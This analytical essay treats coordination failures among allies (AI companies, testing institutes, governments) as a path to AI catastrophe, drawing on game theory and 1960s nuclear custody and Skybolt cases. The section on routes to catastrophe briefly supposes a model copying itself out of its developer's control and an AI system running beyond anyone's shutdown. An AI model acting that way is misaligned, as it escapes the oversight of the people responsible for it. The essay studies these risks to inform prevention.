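# Coordination failures among allied actors as a source of catastrophic AI risk

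## How partners with the same goal can cause a disaster

A coordination failure is a bad outcome that every party wanted to avoid and could have avoided by matching their actions or beliefs. In a small example, two friends who want to meet at a station each make a sensible guess about which entrance to use, but end up waiting at different ones.

Advanced AI creates new occasions for such failures because its safety depends on several organisations at once. A company that builds a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, may give it to a government institute to test for dangerous abilities or conduct before release. Allied governments compare their institutes' findings, and allied armed forces use each other's software. One party can therefore rely on work that another has done, or that it wrongly thinks another has done. The worry is that such a mistake,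 combined with a capable enough AI system, could contribute to a catastrophe that nobody in the partnership wanted. No such catastrophe has happened, and the case for the worry rests on theory and on smaller failures, several of them military and decades older than today's AI.

### Terms and boundaries

Allied actors are parties that share a goal and have agreed to cooperate, such as treaty allies, or an AI company and the institute that tests its models. The agreement matters because it gives each party a reason to rely on the others, which strangers and rivals mostly lack.

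Misaligned assumptions are beliefs that two partners hold about each other, or about a shared system, that cannot all be true. Suppose a company believes that an institute has tested the company's new model for the ability to help design pathogens. The institute knows it ran no such test, but believes the company did. Here, an organisation "believes" something when the officials who make the decision act on it. This definition covers the common case in which one office knows a fact that the deciding office does not.

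Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control over AI, or war between major powers. A downed aircraft or a breached government database falls far below that scale.

The closest term in the AI safety literature is miscoordination. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) use it for agents that have the same objective but fail to align their behaviour well enough to achieve it. They distinguish it from conflict, in which agents with differing goals fail to cooperate, and from collusion, in which agents cooperate where people want them to compete. Their taxonomy concerns AI agents, which a developer can give exactly the same goal. Applying it to organisations and states takes some care because no two governments have ever had exactly the same goal, but Hammond and colleagues say miscoordination can also occur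 where interests overlap substantially without being identical. They expect the problem to shrink as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another, but there is no comparable reason to expect ministries to improve.

Most writing on AI catastrophe deals with causes other than coordination failures among partners. Hendrycks and colleagues (2023), cited by Hammond and colleagues, list malicious use, AI races, organisational risks and rogue AIs. In a race, rivals cut corners because each gains by getting ahead, and they may do so even when they understand one another accurately. In misuse and sabotage, somebody wants the harm. As a rough test, if a disaster would still have happened even if every partner had known in time what the others knew, had checked and meant to do, its cause was mainly something other than a coordination failure. These causes can still combine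 in one event, for example when a failure among partners lets a saboteur through.

### How a wrong assumption does harm

Sometimes each party thinks that another has made a check, as in the pathogen test above. This can happen even when nobody is lazy, because a careful institute with a limited budget ought to spend its time on whatever the company hasn't covered. The margin of safety from having testers in both Washington and London disappears if each tests less because the other exists. Either party can correct this kind of error by asking the other directly, if someone thinks to ask.

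Parties can also interpret the same description of a system differently. One engineer may take an "isolated" test computer to have no internet connection, while another takes it to have a filtered one. The difference matters in practice because safety tests of AI models reached real computers in 2026. It is harder to spot than a missing check because each side's documents may be complete and consistent when read alone.

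Hammond and colleagues demonstrated this problem with AI drivers. They trained one language model on American driving conventions, which have drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian conventions, which have them pull over to the left. A third model described each road scene to both. The specialised pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for two unspecialised models. Both drivers were versions of GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old, so the rates are weak evidence about current AI. Each specialised model was following a workable rule, and inspecting either one alone would have revealed nothing wrong.

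In other cases one party knows of a danger and its partners do not. Only the informed party can correct this, because the others have no reason to ask, but it may not warn them because it assumes they already know. There is some evidence that people tend to make this kind of assumption. In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026), participants read short stories about an event that two characters either witnessed together or learned of separately. When the characters had watched the event side by side, 63 percent of answers correctly treated it as justified to credit a character with endlessly nested beliefs about what the two of them knew. When one character had learned of the event without the other's knowledge, 23 percent of answers still treated this inference as justified, although it was not. The participants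 were members of the public judging invented neighbours and car crashes. Officials have procedures for passing on warnings, which may offset this tendency or may encourage it by making it easy to assume that somebody has already followed them.

### The volunteer's dilemma

In *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985), the sociologist Andreas Diekmann introduced a standard mathematical model of the missing check. In this game, one volunteer can benefit the whole group, but everyone would rather somebody else volunteered, and everyone loses if nobody does.

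Suppose that any one of *n* parties can prevent a harm *H*, which would otherwise fall on each of them, by paying a cost *c* smaller than *H*. They decide simultaneously. A party that acts loses *c* whatever the others do. A party that holds back loses nothing if someone else acts, and loses *H* if nobody does. Now let *q* be the probability that any given party holds back. In the symmetric equilibrium all parties follow the same policy and none can do better by changing its own, so acting and holding back must cost the same on average:

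$$c = H q^{n-1}$$

This gives $q = (c/H)^{1/(n-1)}$. The chance that all *n* parties hold back is $q^n$, or

$$(c/H)^{n/(n-1)}$$

If prevention costs one hundredth of the harm, the numbers come out as follows.

| Parties able to act | Chance that a given party holds back | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 3 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 32% | 0.32% |
| 10 | 60% | 0.6% |

A party on its own always acts, because it has nobody to wait for. With two parties, the chance that nobody acts is 1 in 10,000. With five, it is about 3 in 1,000, roughly thirty times as high, and it approaches 1 in 100 as the group grows.

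The result depends on strong assumptions. All the parties lose the same amount by acting and suffer the same harm if nobody acts, they know how many of them there are, one party's action is fully effective, they cannot talk to each other, and each cares only about its own losses. The result depends especially on the assumption of symmetry. Kopányi-Peuker (2018) points out in *Yes, I'll do it* that the game has *n* other equilibria, in each of which exactly one party acts and the chance of failure is zero. An agreement that names the responsible party selects one of these equilibria, so in theory the remedy is easy, as long as that party knows it has been named.

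Experiments support only half of the prediction. *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) found that individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts, but that, contrary to it, larger groups were less likely to end up with no volunteer. In Kopányi-Peuker's experiment, with 648 participants, only 67 percent of groups of three produced a volunteer when acting cost half of the benefit, and 41 percent when it cost four fifths. All sixteen groups of about 15, 39 or 100 members produced at least one. For a group of 15 at the lower cost, the formula gives only slightly better than even odds of a volunteer.

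One reason may be that some people like to be the one who helps. In *Let Me, or Let George?*, Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017) let participants give up one or four dollars to help an unlucky member of their group. They classed between 15 and 36 percent of participants as preferring to be the one who helped, even if someone else would otherwise have done it. An organisation with a strong sense of mission could behave similarly. On this evidence, adding a fifth tester probably doesn't make it more likely that a model goes untested, though it probably does mean that each tester does less.

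The participants in these experiments knew that the task was still open, but partners with misaligned assumptions don't, which makes their position much worse than the table shows. Suppose each of two parties is 99.5 percent sure that the other has already made a check. Making the check means a loss of 1 percent of the harm *H*, as before, while skipping it means an expected loss of 0.5 percent. Both parties therefore skip it, which is reasonable given what they believe, and the chance that nobody acts rises from 1 in 10,000 to 100 percent.

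How partners act depends on what they think the others know. *Recursive mentalizing and common knowledge in the bystander effect* (2016) reports three experiments with groups of two or five people and a fictional person in need of help. The researchers varied what each participant knew about the others' knowledge. Willingness to help rose and fell as they added layers of knowledge (John knows that Michael knows that John knows), apparently because people held back when they expected someone else to feel obliged. Telling a partner about a problem can thus lower the chance that either party deals with it, unless they also agree on who will.

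### Why one more confirmation may not be enough

Keeping each other informed and confirming what they have heard helps partners a great deal in ordinary life. In some situations, though, no number of confirmations is enough, for reasons to do with common knowledge.

A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which each student knows that the instructor will be late, but may think she is the only one who does. When one student says it aloud, nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but they all now know that the others know, and can make plans together.

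In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein used a puzzle called the electronic mail game to show how much this difference can matter. In a more concrete version, two allied governments run copies of the same AI system. On most days the system is harmless and both should leave it on. If it turns dangerous, both should shut it down, and a joint shutdown is then worth *M* to each. A government that shuts down alone loses *L*, which is larger than *M*, because it gives up the system's services while the other copy keeps running.

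Only the first government can see whether the system is dangerous. If it is, that government's computer automatically sends a warning. The second government's computer automatically confirms receipt, the first confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a small probability *ε* of being lost, and the exchange stops when one is. Officials on each side see only how many messages their own computer has sent.

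Start with the second government when it has received nothing. Most likely there is no danger, so it leaves the system on. Next, consider the first government when it has sent a warning and has had no reply. Either the warning went astray, with probability *ε*, or the warning arrived and the confirmation went astray, with probability $(1-\varepsilon)\varepsilon$. The chance that it was the warning is therefore

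$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\varepsilon} = \frac{1}{2-\varepsilon}$$

which is always a little more than one half. With one message in a hundred going astray it is 50.3 percent. So the first government, looking at the silence, must think it more likely than not that its partner has heard nothing and will leave the system on. Shutting down would mean a better-than-even chance of losing *L* against a smaller chance of gaining the smaller amount *M*. It leaves the system on too, although it knows of the danger.

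Suppose the second government has received the warning, sent its confirmation and heard nothing more. Its confirmation is slightly more likely to have been lost than the reply to it. If the confirmation was lost, the first government is in the position just described and will not act, so the second government will not act either. The same reasoning applies after ten messages or a hundred, because each extra confirmation leaves its sender unsure whether it arrived. Both governments know about the danger and know that the other knows, but this doubt is enough to keep them from acting, and the system stays on.

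Real officials don't behave this way, because people stop counting layers of knowledge after two or three and then act, and a phone call usually settles the matter. The result also depends on *L* being larger than *M*. If the loss from shutting down alone is small enough, the argument fails at the first step. But according to *Faulty Communication*, the result survives more realistic timing of messages, and it extends to more than two players who meet publicly but never all together, as members of a large alliance often do.

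Partners seem able to avoid this problem by changing how they share information. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* describes a version of the game in which a mediator informs both players symmetrically. If messages rarely fail, the players can then coordinate on the riskier and more rewarding action. People seem to grasp this intuitively. De Freitas and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which participants imagined themselves as hunters who could catch large prey only together. They were more willing to try after a smoke signal visible to both than after a series of one-way messages. For allied governments, the equivalent is one call with everybody on the line rather than a string of bilateral emails, and it matters most when a government would lose a lot by acting alone.

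### Three routes to catastrophe

There seem to be three plausible ways for a failure of this sort to lead to mass death, loss of control or war. All three are hypotheses, because no one has observed any of them from beginning to end.

One path to disaster is the release of a dangerous model that nobody tested for the relevant ability. The company thinks the institute tested for it, the institute thinks the company did, and the model is released with safeguards (the filters and monitors that block harmful use) designed for a less dangerous product. Someone then uses it to kill people on a large scale. This requires that the model really has the ability, that the safeguards don't happen to stop the attack anyway, and that a capable person wants to do harm. Misuse is still the direct cause, but the coordination failure removes a barrier that everyone thought was in place. The company can withdraw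 the model once the mistake is discovered if it runs the model on its own computers, but not if it has published the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

Partners may also be too slow to act together against an AI system that is already out of control. Copies might be running on several companies' computers in several countries, so a shutdown by any one company or country would achieve little. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing such events and neglect what the various parties would do together if prevention failed. In a crisis, those parties would either be discussing essential questions for the first time or deciding without knowing each other's reasoning. One of Mengesha's examples is a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve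 itself further, leaving everybody unsure how serious the situation is. Mengesha proposes a registry in which companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies file "if-then" plans in advance, stating what would trigger action, what they would do and with what resources. Mengesha cites the International Health Regulations, which require states to report outbreaks within set times, as a precedent. The registry is still a proposal, so there are no results to judge it by.

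Finally, allies can cause a disaster through military escalation. Suppose one ally's AI system flags an incoming attack and a second ally's system appears to confirm it. Commanders treat the alerts as independent because they do not know that both systems use the same sensor data. Or suppose one ally moves its forces, assuming the other has authorised the move, and an adversary mistakes this for a coordinated attack. The outcome then depends heavily on the adversary, whose fears the allies do not control. Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, describes a related danger between opposing AI systems, in which one side means its threat but the other takes it for a bluff, so the conflict escalates even though both would have preferred a settlement.

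Of the three scenarios, the slow response depends most directly on coordination, because joint action would stop the harm. The untested release also requires a malicious user, and the escalation requires a frightened rival. All three require several other protections to fail at about the same time, which is a good reason not to estimate the probability of catastrophe from the formula for the volunteer's dilemma.

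### The objection from conflicts of interest

A sceptic can reply that most of these failures are really conflicts of interest, and that the wrong assumption is an excuse people find afterwards. For example, a company that says it assumed the institute would run an expensive test also saved money by not running it, and a government that says it did not realise its ally was unaware of a breach also avoided an embarrassing call.

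The volunteer's dilemma, which Diekmann called a conflict game, involves a conflict because every party wants the harm prevented but wants someone else to do it. Mengesha also explains the lack of preparation for AI emergencies mostly by incentives, since whoever prepares bears the burden while everyone shares the benefits. The electronic mail game is a much clearer example of failure between partners with the same goal, because its two governments want exactly the same thing in every situation and still fail to coordinate.

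Pure coordination problems and prisoner's dilemmas call for different remedies. Torges explains that in a pure coordination problem, an agreement largely enforces itself, because a party that breaks it harms itself as well as its partner. The parties only need to reach the agreement and make sure that everyone knows its terms. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by breaking its word, so an agreement needs monitoring and enforcement. Many real partnerships fall between the two. Torges gives the example of two friends who would much rather go to a concert together than alone, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. They have to bargain over which concert to attend before they can coordinate, and may end up at different ones.

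If partners failed because of a wrong belief, the useful measures are routine ones, such as a list of who tests what, agreed definitions, and a warning that reaches everybody at once. A better contact list won't help if one partner gained by staying silent. That case requires inspections, legal duties or penalties that make silence less attractive, although penalties may also lead honest partners to hide their mistakes.

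Cases are hard to judge when self-interest helped produce the mistaken belief. An official who saves a month's work by assuming that an ally has run the test has little reason to check, but may sincerely believe the test was done. Asking whether the parties would have acted differently had they known the truth gives only a partial answer, because it doesn't explain why nobody tried to find out.

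## Who controlled American nuclear weapons on allied aircraft, 1960 to 1962

By 1960 the United States kept nuclear weapons in Europe for its NATO allies to use in a war with the Soviet Union. An ally such as West Germany supplied the aircraft, the pilots and most of the guards, and the United States supplied the bombs. American law barred the government from giving nuclear weapons to other countries, so each bomb had to stay in American possession until the president released it, an arrangement officials called custody.

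The rule had been stricter under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which left nuclear weapons in peacetime with a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, and kept them even from the American armed forces. *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*, a White House staff paper, traced the exceptions back to 1950, when some non-nuclear bomb parts went to bases in Britain.

In January 1958, when the government wanted Congress to loosen the law, General Loper of the Defense Department said allied crews could load everything into their aircraft and missiles except the nuclear component, which Americans would hold until the president authorised its release. This plan didn't last, because NATO wanted some aircraft ready to leave within fifteen minutes, which apparently left too little time to fit the component at night or in bad weather. The next generation of bombs also came as sealed units, with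 no separate component to hold back.

### What visitors found at the bases

In November and December 1960, five members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear weapons, inspected more than fifteen nuclear sites in eight countries. Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, advised them. The following February, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1961) wrote to President Kennedy, warning of accidents and unauthorised use under what it called a "fictional" system of custody. In a well-known story from the tour, the details of which are uncertain, a young American sentry guarding a nuclear-armed allied aircraft was asked how he would stop the pilot from taking off without permission. He said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

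Firmer evidence comes from April 1962, when nine officials from the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission toured the bases again with three observers. One observer, from the State Department, wrote the report *Operation of NATO Stockpile Program* (1962). At a German air base he found eight American officers and 48 enlisted men, none of whom counted as guards. German personnel controlled the gate to the area where two armed aircraft stood ready. The American visitors could enter only because the base commander's German superiors had sent permission the day before.

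One American with a pistol and one German with a machine pistol stood beside each loaded aircraft. The American had orders to use his weapon only to defend his own life or if the Germans asked him to. A circle painted on the ground marked an area that nobody was supposed to enter alone. The rule was meant for two Americans watching each other, but one of the two was now a German. Once an aircraft was in position, the bomb needed no further work until the pilot armed it in the air.

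The Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey, which had their warheads attached, were somewhat better protected. An American officer wore the keys needed to prepare them for launch. A determined crew that got past that officer could still have reached the firing circuit, given time, but only Americans at NATO's military headquarters knew how to calculate new targets. The Americans, however, could not remove the warheads from the missiles without the host country's help. The observer called American custody of these warheads "essentially symbolic".

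Weapons in storage were better protected than weapons that were ready to use. At the Army's storage sites, American guards had authority to shoot, and the warheads were kept apart from the rockets. Americans also controlled the fenced storage areas at the air bases.

Even the storage areas had gaps in security. At the German base, one American watched the gate with a German translator, who counted as the second person under the two-person rule. Apparently nobody had told the translator that he was supposed to stop anyone, even an American, from entering a bunker alone.

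### What each party believed

Most members of Congress thought the government was keeping nuclear weapons in American hands, as the law required. In the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Executive Session* (1962), chairman Chet Holifield said they were wrong and that the committee could not keep letting them believe this. He wanted the government to consider changing the law rather than keep up what he called an illegal fiction.

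The State Department's lawyers had made the same mistake in more detail. In August 1961, they and the Defense Department defended the arrangement in a joint legal memorandum, arguing in part that Americans controlled access to the weapons and guarded them. Eight months later, a State Department observer found that Americans were neither controlling access nor guarding the weapons at the Air Force sites with loaded aircraft and missiles. The United States had also told the Soviet Union that American custody of the Jupiters was "exclusive".

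Few people at the State Department had seen the sites. One official tried to visit them in 1960 but was unable to. Afterwards a colleague, Philip Farley, wanted the department to assure General Lauris Norstad, NATO's commander in Europe, that its interest did not mean it doubted his competence, according to OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*.

The American military made little effort to hide the facts from the 1962 party. Its briefers said repeatedly that custodians were not guards. To the Air Force, custody meant keeping a weapon under observation and being able to account for it. The Atomic Energy Act didn't settle what custody required, because it uses the terms "transfer" and "possession" but never "custody". A definition that officials had discussed in 1958 required enough control that no one could take a weapon without using force. One man with a pistol arguably met that test, although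 he couldn't have stopped a squadron. Two engineers might similarly mean different things by an "isolated" computer, but with "custody", one of the meanings had legal consequences.

It is harder to say what the allied crews believed, because American generals in Paris had asked the 1962 party to limit what it discussed with allied personnel, fearing they would think they were under investigation. The observer suggested inviting allied foreign and defence ministers to the bases to see how little they need worry about whether they could order their own units into action, so he evidently thought some ministers believed the Americans could stop them. If he was right, those ministers and the American lawyers shared a false belief that anyone working beside the aircraft could have corrected.

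Early on, Kennedy wondered whether control of the weapons "actually conformed to law", according to the National Security Archive. He and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending more of them to allied forces until plans for better protection were under way. But at a meeting with the committee in May 1962, White House officials advised against publicly describing custody of the alert aircraft in any detail until new locks had made it more effective, according to *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* (1962).

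### Honest mistake or convenience

Some of this ignorance benefited the officials who could have ended it. Holifield complained in his letter that the Defense Department had not given the committee information the law required. The Eisenhower administration had also resisted openly asking Congress to authorise "joint possession", because a new law might limit its freedom of action.

The committee also had its own interests. The State Department's Office of Special Assistant to the Secretary for Atomic Energy Matters (1961) wrote in an internal appraisal that many of the members had found in Europe what they hoped to find. This weakens the evidence from their tour, but the State Department's own observer reached much the same conclusion in 1962, after his department had defended the arrangement. In between, according to OpEdNews, a task force under General Earle Partridge judged the weapons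 under American control adequately safe but recommended steps to stop anyone from seizing those assigned to allies.

The observer worried most that in a crisis with the Soviet Union an ally might disagree with Washington and deliberately take the weapons. Better information would not have prevented this, because the two governments would have wanted different things. The false belief about custody did harm earlier, by leaving Congress and the lawyers satisfied with a safeguard that barely existed. No ally is known to have tried to take a weapon, and the observer saw what looked like excellent working relations on the bases. This goodwill was probably the main protection, rather than the custodian's pistol.

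### The permissive action link

During the 1960 tour, Agnew suggested putting an electronic device on each weapon, with Americans holding the master control. Holifield later said the committee had been thinking of espionage, sabotage and a "Colonel's Revolt", in which some of an ally's officers seized the weapons. The resulting device became known as the permissive action link, or PAL. In Los Alamos Science's *Harold Agnew Speaks Out*, Agnew said he "had a hand with President Kennedy" in it.

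A PAL is a coded lock on a nuclear weapon. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, described the first versions in a May 1962 memorandum, part of the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). Bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that kept the weapon from working until the lock received a preset number. Bombs that could not easily take this device would get a combination lock over the socket for an arming plug. Crews would keep the plugs for these bombs, and for short-range missiles, in safes that could destroy their contents.

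Wiesner listed four things such a lock might do, each harder than the one before:

1. stop a mentally disturbed individual from using a weapon
2. meet the legal and political requirements of American control
3. stop American or allied forces from using weapons without authority in a crisis or in battle
4. make a weapon useless to a group or a foreign power that had seized it

He thought the available equipment would probably stop a disturbed individual and would certainly deter unauthorised use by military units. He left the legal question to others. The equipment could not reliably protect a seized weapon, because a skilled group with enough time might get round the lock. Preventing that would take further work on a weapon that destroyed itself when tampered with.

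The protection also depended on who held the number. If a distant headquarters held it, the crew at the base could not use the weapon without a message. Giving it to the American officer at the base would keep the weapon as ready as before, but anyone who overpowered or persuaded him would have the number too. Wiesner presented this flexibility as an advantage, which it was for the generals.

On 6 June 1962, in National Security Action Memorandum 160, Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those of American forces. This was the widest of the five options Wiesner had set out. The narrowest would have covered only the Jupiters and the bombs on allied alert aircraft. OpEdNews suggests that Kennedy may have rejected it because it singled out the allies. Kennedy also told the Atomic Energy Commission to start urgent research on more advanced locks.

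### Readiness, cost and delay

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness. In September, shortly before he left to succeed Norstad, their chairman, General Lyman Lemnitzer, told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that a nuclear explosion might destroy the headquarters that held the codes, or cut its communications, and leave American troops with weapons they couldn't unlock. In the Nevada Test Site Oral History Project's *Interview with Harold M. Agnew* (2005), Agnew also spoke of military opposition.

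Lemnitzer had reason to worry about communications. At one base, the committee had found Americans relying on commercial and local telephone lines to reach Norstad in Paris. Wiesner answered that any unit able to receive an order to fire could receive the unlocking code with it. This seems right unless a commander wants to be able to fire when no order can reach him, which the lock was partly meant to prevent.

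Holifield partly agreed with the generals. He wanted locks on weapons that foreign forces could reach, but thought locks on American ships would only cause delay.

Money was a smaller obstacle. The government asked Congress for $23.3 million to develop and produce the devices, and Wiesner considered the cost relatively small.

Installing the locks was a bigger problem. Wiesner estimated that the full programme would take until August 1964, but the administration had already decided to send about 1,000 more warheads for allied forces without waiting for the locks. That would bring the total to roughly 1,580 by July 1962. The deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, admitted that this was doing things in the wrong order. The United States had sold its allies aircraft and missiles meant for nuclear warheads, and now felt obliged to supply the warheads.

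The Jupiter missiles in Turkey still had no locks during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, and the Joint Chiefs ordered the American commander there to destroy or disable the missiles if anyone tried to fire them without Kennedy's authority. According to the observer's report, this could be done quickly, for example by puncturing a missile with rifle fire or damaging the launch equipment with a grenade. These methods would have prevented a launch but left the warheads where they were.

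Later locks came closer to Wiesner's fourth aim. Stein and Feaver (1987) explain in *Assuring control of nuclear weapons* that the designers worried less about someone guessing the code than about someone bypassing the lock. From 1961 the Livermore weapons laboratory worked on a system that would make a weapon unusable if anyone interfered with its lock, and by 1964 it had shown that the approach worked. Weapons with the later locks stop working permanently after too many wrong codes. But in 1981 about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still relied on older, mechanical locks.

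### How far the comparison with AI goes

The locks made the arrangement less dependent on trust. Before them, American control depended on German guards and pilots following the agreed procedure, and on officials in Washington knowing what the procedure was. With a lock in place, an ally that had the aircraft and the bomb, and intended to use it, would still lack the code. Congress could now check whether a safeguard existed by asking which weapons had locks and who held the codes, without first having to decide what "custody" meant.

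Any lesson for AI from the weapons controls of 1962 is an inference. An AI company that gives a government institute a model to test can trust the institute's rules about where the model runs and what it can reach, or it can keep the model on its own computers and cut off access regardless of what the institute does. The second arrangement resembles a PAL with the code held at headquarters and has a similar drawback, since the institute can't continue its work if the connection or the company fails. A technical barrier also has to work the way both partners think it does, and some test environments used in 2026 did not.

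The comparison is much weaker once a partner has the model's weights. The Americans could count their warheads, send a technician to fit a lock to each one, and know when the job was finished. Weights are a file, and a lock on one copy does not affect other copies made earlier. A warhead lock also had only one event to block, detonation, and it interrupted no everyday use. A model may answer harmless and dangerous questions in the same way, so a lock that reliably stopped the dangerous answers might also stop much of the useful work.

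Inspection probably applies to AI better than the lock does. Washington learned who controlled the bombs because a few people with the authority to ask questions visited the aircraft in person. A company and an institute could likewise inspect a test computer in person before either signs a statement about how isolated it is.

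## The cancelled Skybolt missile, 1962

Britain, unlike West Germany, made its own nuclear bombs, so American custody did not apply to them. By 1960 its problem was how to deliver them. Soviet air defences were becoming a serious threat to the Royal Air Force's V-bombers, and Britain had spent about £60 million on Blue Streak, a ballistic missile to be fired from British soil. Harold Macmillan, the prime minister, later explained that on a small, crowded island the missiles would have had to be near towns, exposed to observation and agitators. He told President Eisenhower that Britain would drop Blue Streak if it could get a replacement.

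Skybolt was a ballistic missile that a bomber would release about 1,000 nautical miles from its target, well away from the defences around it. The Americans were also building Polaris, a missile fired from submarines. Skybolt suited Britain because it already had the bombers and the missile was cheap. According to Time's *The Scrap over Skybolt*, the United States would pay for development and charge Britain only for producing the missiles it ordered.

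### What the two governments wrote down

In *Skybolt and Polaris*, a memorandum of March 1960, the Americans offered to sell Britain Skybolt missiles, without warheads, in 1965 or later, subject to the "successful and timely completion" of their development. They declined to discuss a separate British deal on Polaris until NATO had settled its need for medium-range missiles. They also welcomed Macmillan's assurance that, "in the same spirit of cooperation", Britain would in principle make room for American Polaris support ships in Scottish ports.

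The two defence ministers, Thomas Gates and Harold Watkinson, then agreed to slightly firmer terms. Gates promised "every reasonable effort" to finish the missile and said Britain would have full access to information about it. Watkinson said Britain intended to order about a hundred if Skybolt worked and fitted its bombers.

Neither text covered what the United States would owe Britain if it cancelled the missile. Neither offered the Scottish base in exchange for Skybolt, although Macmillan understood it that way. In December 1962 he told the Americans that he was relying on a "gentlemen's understanding" with Eisenhower, who had wanted the base at Holy Loch in return, rather than on the terms of the agreement. Kennedy, who had succeeded Eisenhower almost two years earlier, inherited the documents but had not been party to the understanding.

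### Why Washington lost interest

American experts had doubted Skybolt from the start. The US Air Force wanted it in service by 1963, but a Defense Department committee concluded that the program could not meet its requirements on schedule, according to *The Skybolt Air-Launched Ballistic Missile Program* (President's Science Advisory Committee, 1960).

In December 1961 Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, complained to the Air Force about Skybolt's rising costs and warned, in *GAM-87A Skybolt Revised Program* (1961), that there were limits to what the country should pay. He thought the missile was mainly useful for destroying air defences. He considered it a poor choice for retaliation against cities, because the bombers carrying it were unlikely to survive long in a war. Britain, however, wanted it for retaliation. The same delay or overspend had very different consequences for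 the two countries, because Britain's whole future force depended on Skybolt, which was only an accessory to a large American force that already included other missiles.

By December 1962 all five test flights had failed, three because of the first stage and two because of the second. McNamara put the missile's likely reliability at 20 to 30 percent. Kennedy said the United States would have gone ahead anyway if it had no alternative. But it had Polaris and, for its bombers, Hound Dog, an older air-launched missile.

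### Five weeks of waiting

Peter Thorneycroft, the new British defence minister, visited the United States in September 1962. He later told the House of Commons that he had heard concern about costs but had been assured that American plans assumed delivery, according to the official parliamentary record (Hansard, *HC Deb 17 December 1962*). Unnamed American officials insisted that they had made their doubts perfectly clear to him during the visit, according to *Britain Given Ample Warning On Skybolt*, an NZPA-Reuter news report from that December. Both accounts could be true if the Americans talked at length about money and then confirmed that the missile was still in the programme.

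In early November McNamara told Thorneycroft that Skybolt was under review, and promised to decide nothing without the fullest consultation. The State Department had already written a paper on what abandoning the missile would mean for Britain. McNamara and Thorneycroft did not discuss Skybolt face to face until 11 December.

According to the usual account, which goes back to an investigation by the political scientist Richard Neustadt, McNamara and Thorneycroft each spent those weeks expecting the other to make a proposal. McNamara thought Thorneycroft would work out what Britain needed and ask for it, while Thorneycroft thought McNamara would arrive with an offer of Polaris.

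The surviving records fit this fairly well. The White House's *Last conversation with the President before NATO meeting of December 1962* (1962) describes McNamara's plans on the day before he saw Thorneycroft. He would offer to let Britain pay to finish Skybolt, buy an adapted Hound Dog, or join a "multilateral" force run jointly by several NATO countries. Polaris might come up later, on condition that it became part of such a force. McNamara didn't expect the British to like any of the three offers, at least at first. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, leaned towards a major effort to help Britain meet the cost of Skybolt, but Kennedy was not eager to pay much for a weapon that only the British would use. Thorneycroft told the Commons a week later that Polaris was the most important of the possible alternatives.

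McNamara had good reason not to raise Polaris himself. American policy was against separate national nuclear forces, and an early offer would have committed Kennedy to helping one before anyone had decided what to tell France and Germany. Thorneycroft's motives are harder to document. A request for Polaris in November would have conceded that Skybolt was finished before the Americans had said so, which would have weakened any British claim to compensation. The request might also have leaked. When Thorneycroft did face the Commons, Labour's George Brown accused the government of persistently denying that the missile was a gamble.

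### Three days at Nassau

Kennedy and Macmillan met in Nassau from 18 to 21 December. Kennedy offered to split the remaining development cost of about $200 million equally, a better offer than the one McNamara had taken to London. It might have been enough in November, but by now newspapers in both countries had reported that Skybolt would be late, expensive and unreliable. Thorneycroft said these reports were his difficulty in Parliament.

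Macmillan wanted Polaris. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1962), he said one horse was lame and the other could run, so Britain should change horses. Kennedy answered that these were two different races. He expected bombers to fade out after 1970, whereas Polaris would keep Britain a nuclear power for much longer. France would then want to know why it could not have the same.

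The next morning Macmillan accepted that Polaris was more than a substitute, but he would not give up a force under British command. According to the State Department's record of the meeting, he warned that failure would mean an "agonizing reappraisal" of British military and political policies. The two governments agreed that the United States would sell Polaris missiles without warheads, and that Britain would assign its submarines to NATO except when it judged that "supreme national interests" were at stake. They signed a formal sales agreement in April 1963.

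### Neustadt's explanation

In March 1963 Kennedy asked Neustadt, a former member of Truman's White House staff, to find out how two such friendly governments had ended up in the Skybolt dispute. Neustadt wrote a confidential study for Kennedy alone. A version appeared in *Alliance Politics* in 1970, as Freedman (1980) notes in *From Skybolt to Polaris*, and the study itself was published as *Report to JFK* (Neustadt, 1999).

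Neustadt's account begins with each government assuming that the other's domestic politics resembled its own. At Nassau, Macmillan said he had heard doubts about Skybolt from time to time but had assumed that in the United States, as in England, rival firms and services were always spreading such rumours. On the American side, McNamara and Bundy suspected that Britain might not have bought the missile anyway. They seem to have treated it as a purchase that a government could quietly drop, but Macmillan had staked his defence policy on it.

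Officials then softened what they told each other. McNamara's promise in November to consult before deciding was formally correct, but by 10 December he plainly expected cancellation and was preparing to defend it. A minister who wanted Skybolt to survive could take "under review" to mean that a strong protest might save it. Thorneycroft stressed how serious cancellation would be for Britain but did not say what Britain would want instead.

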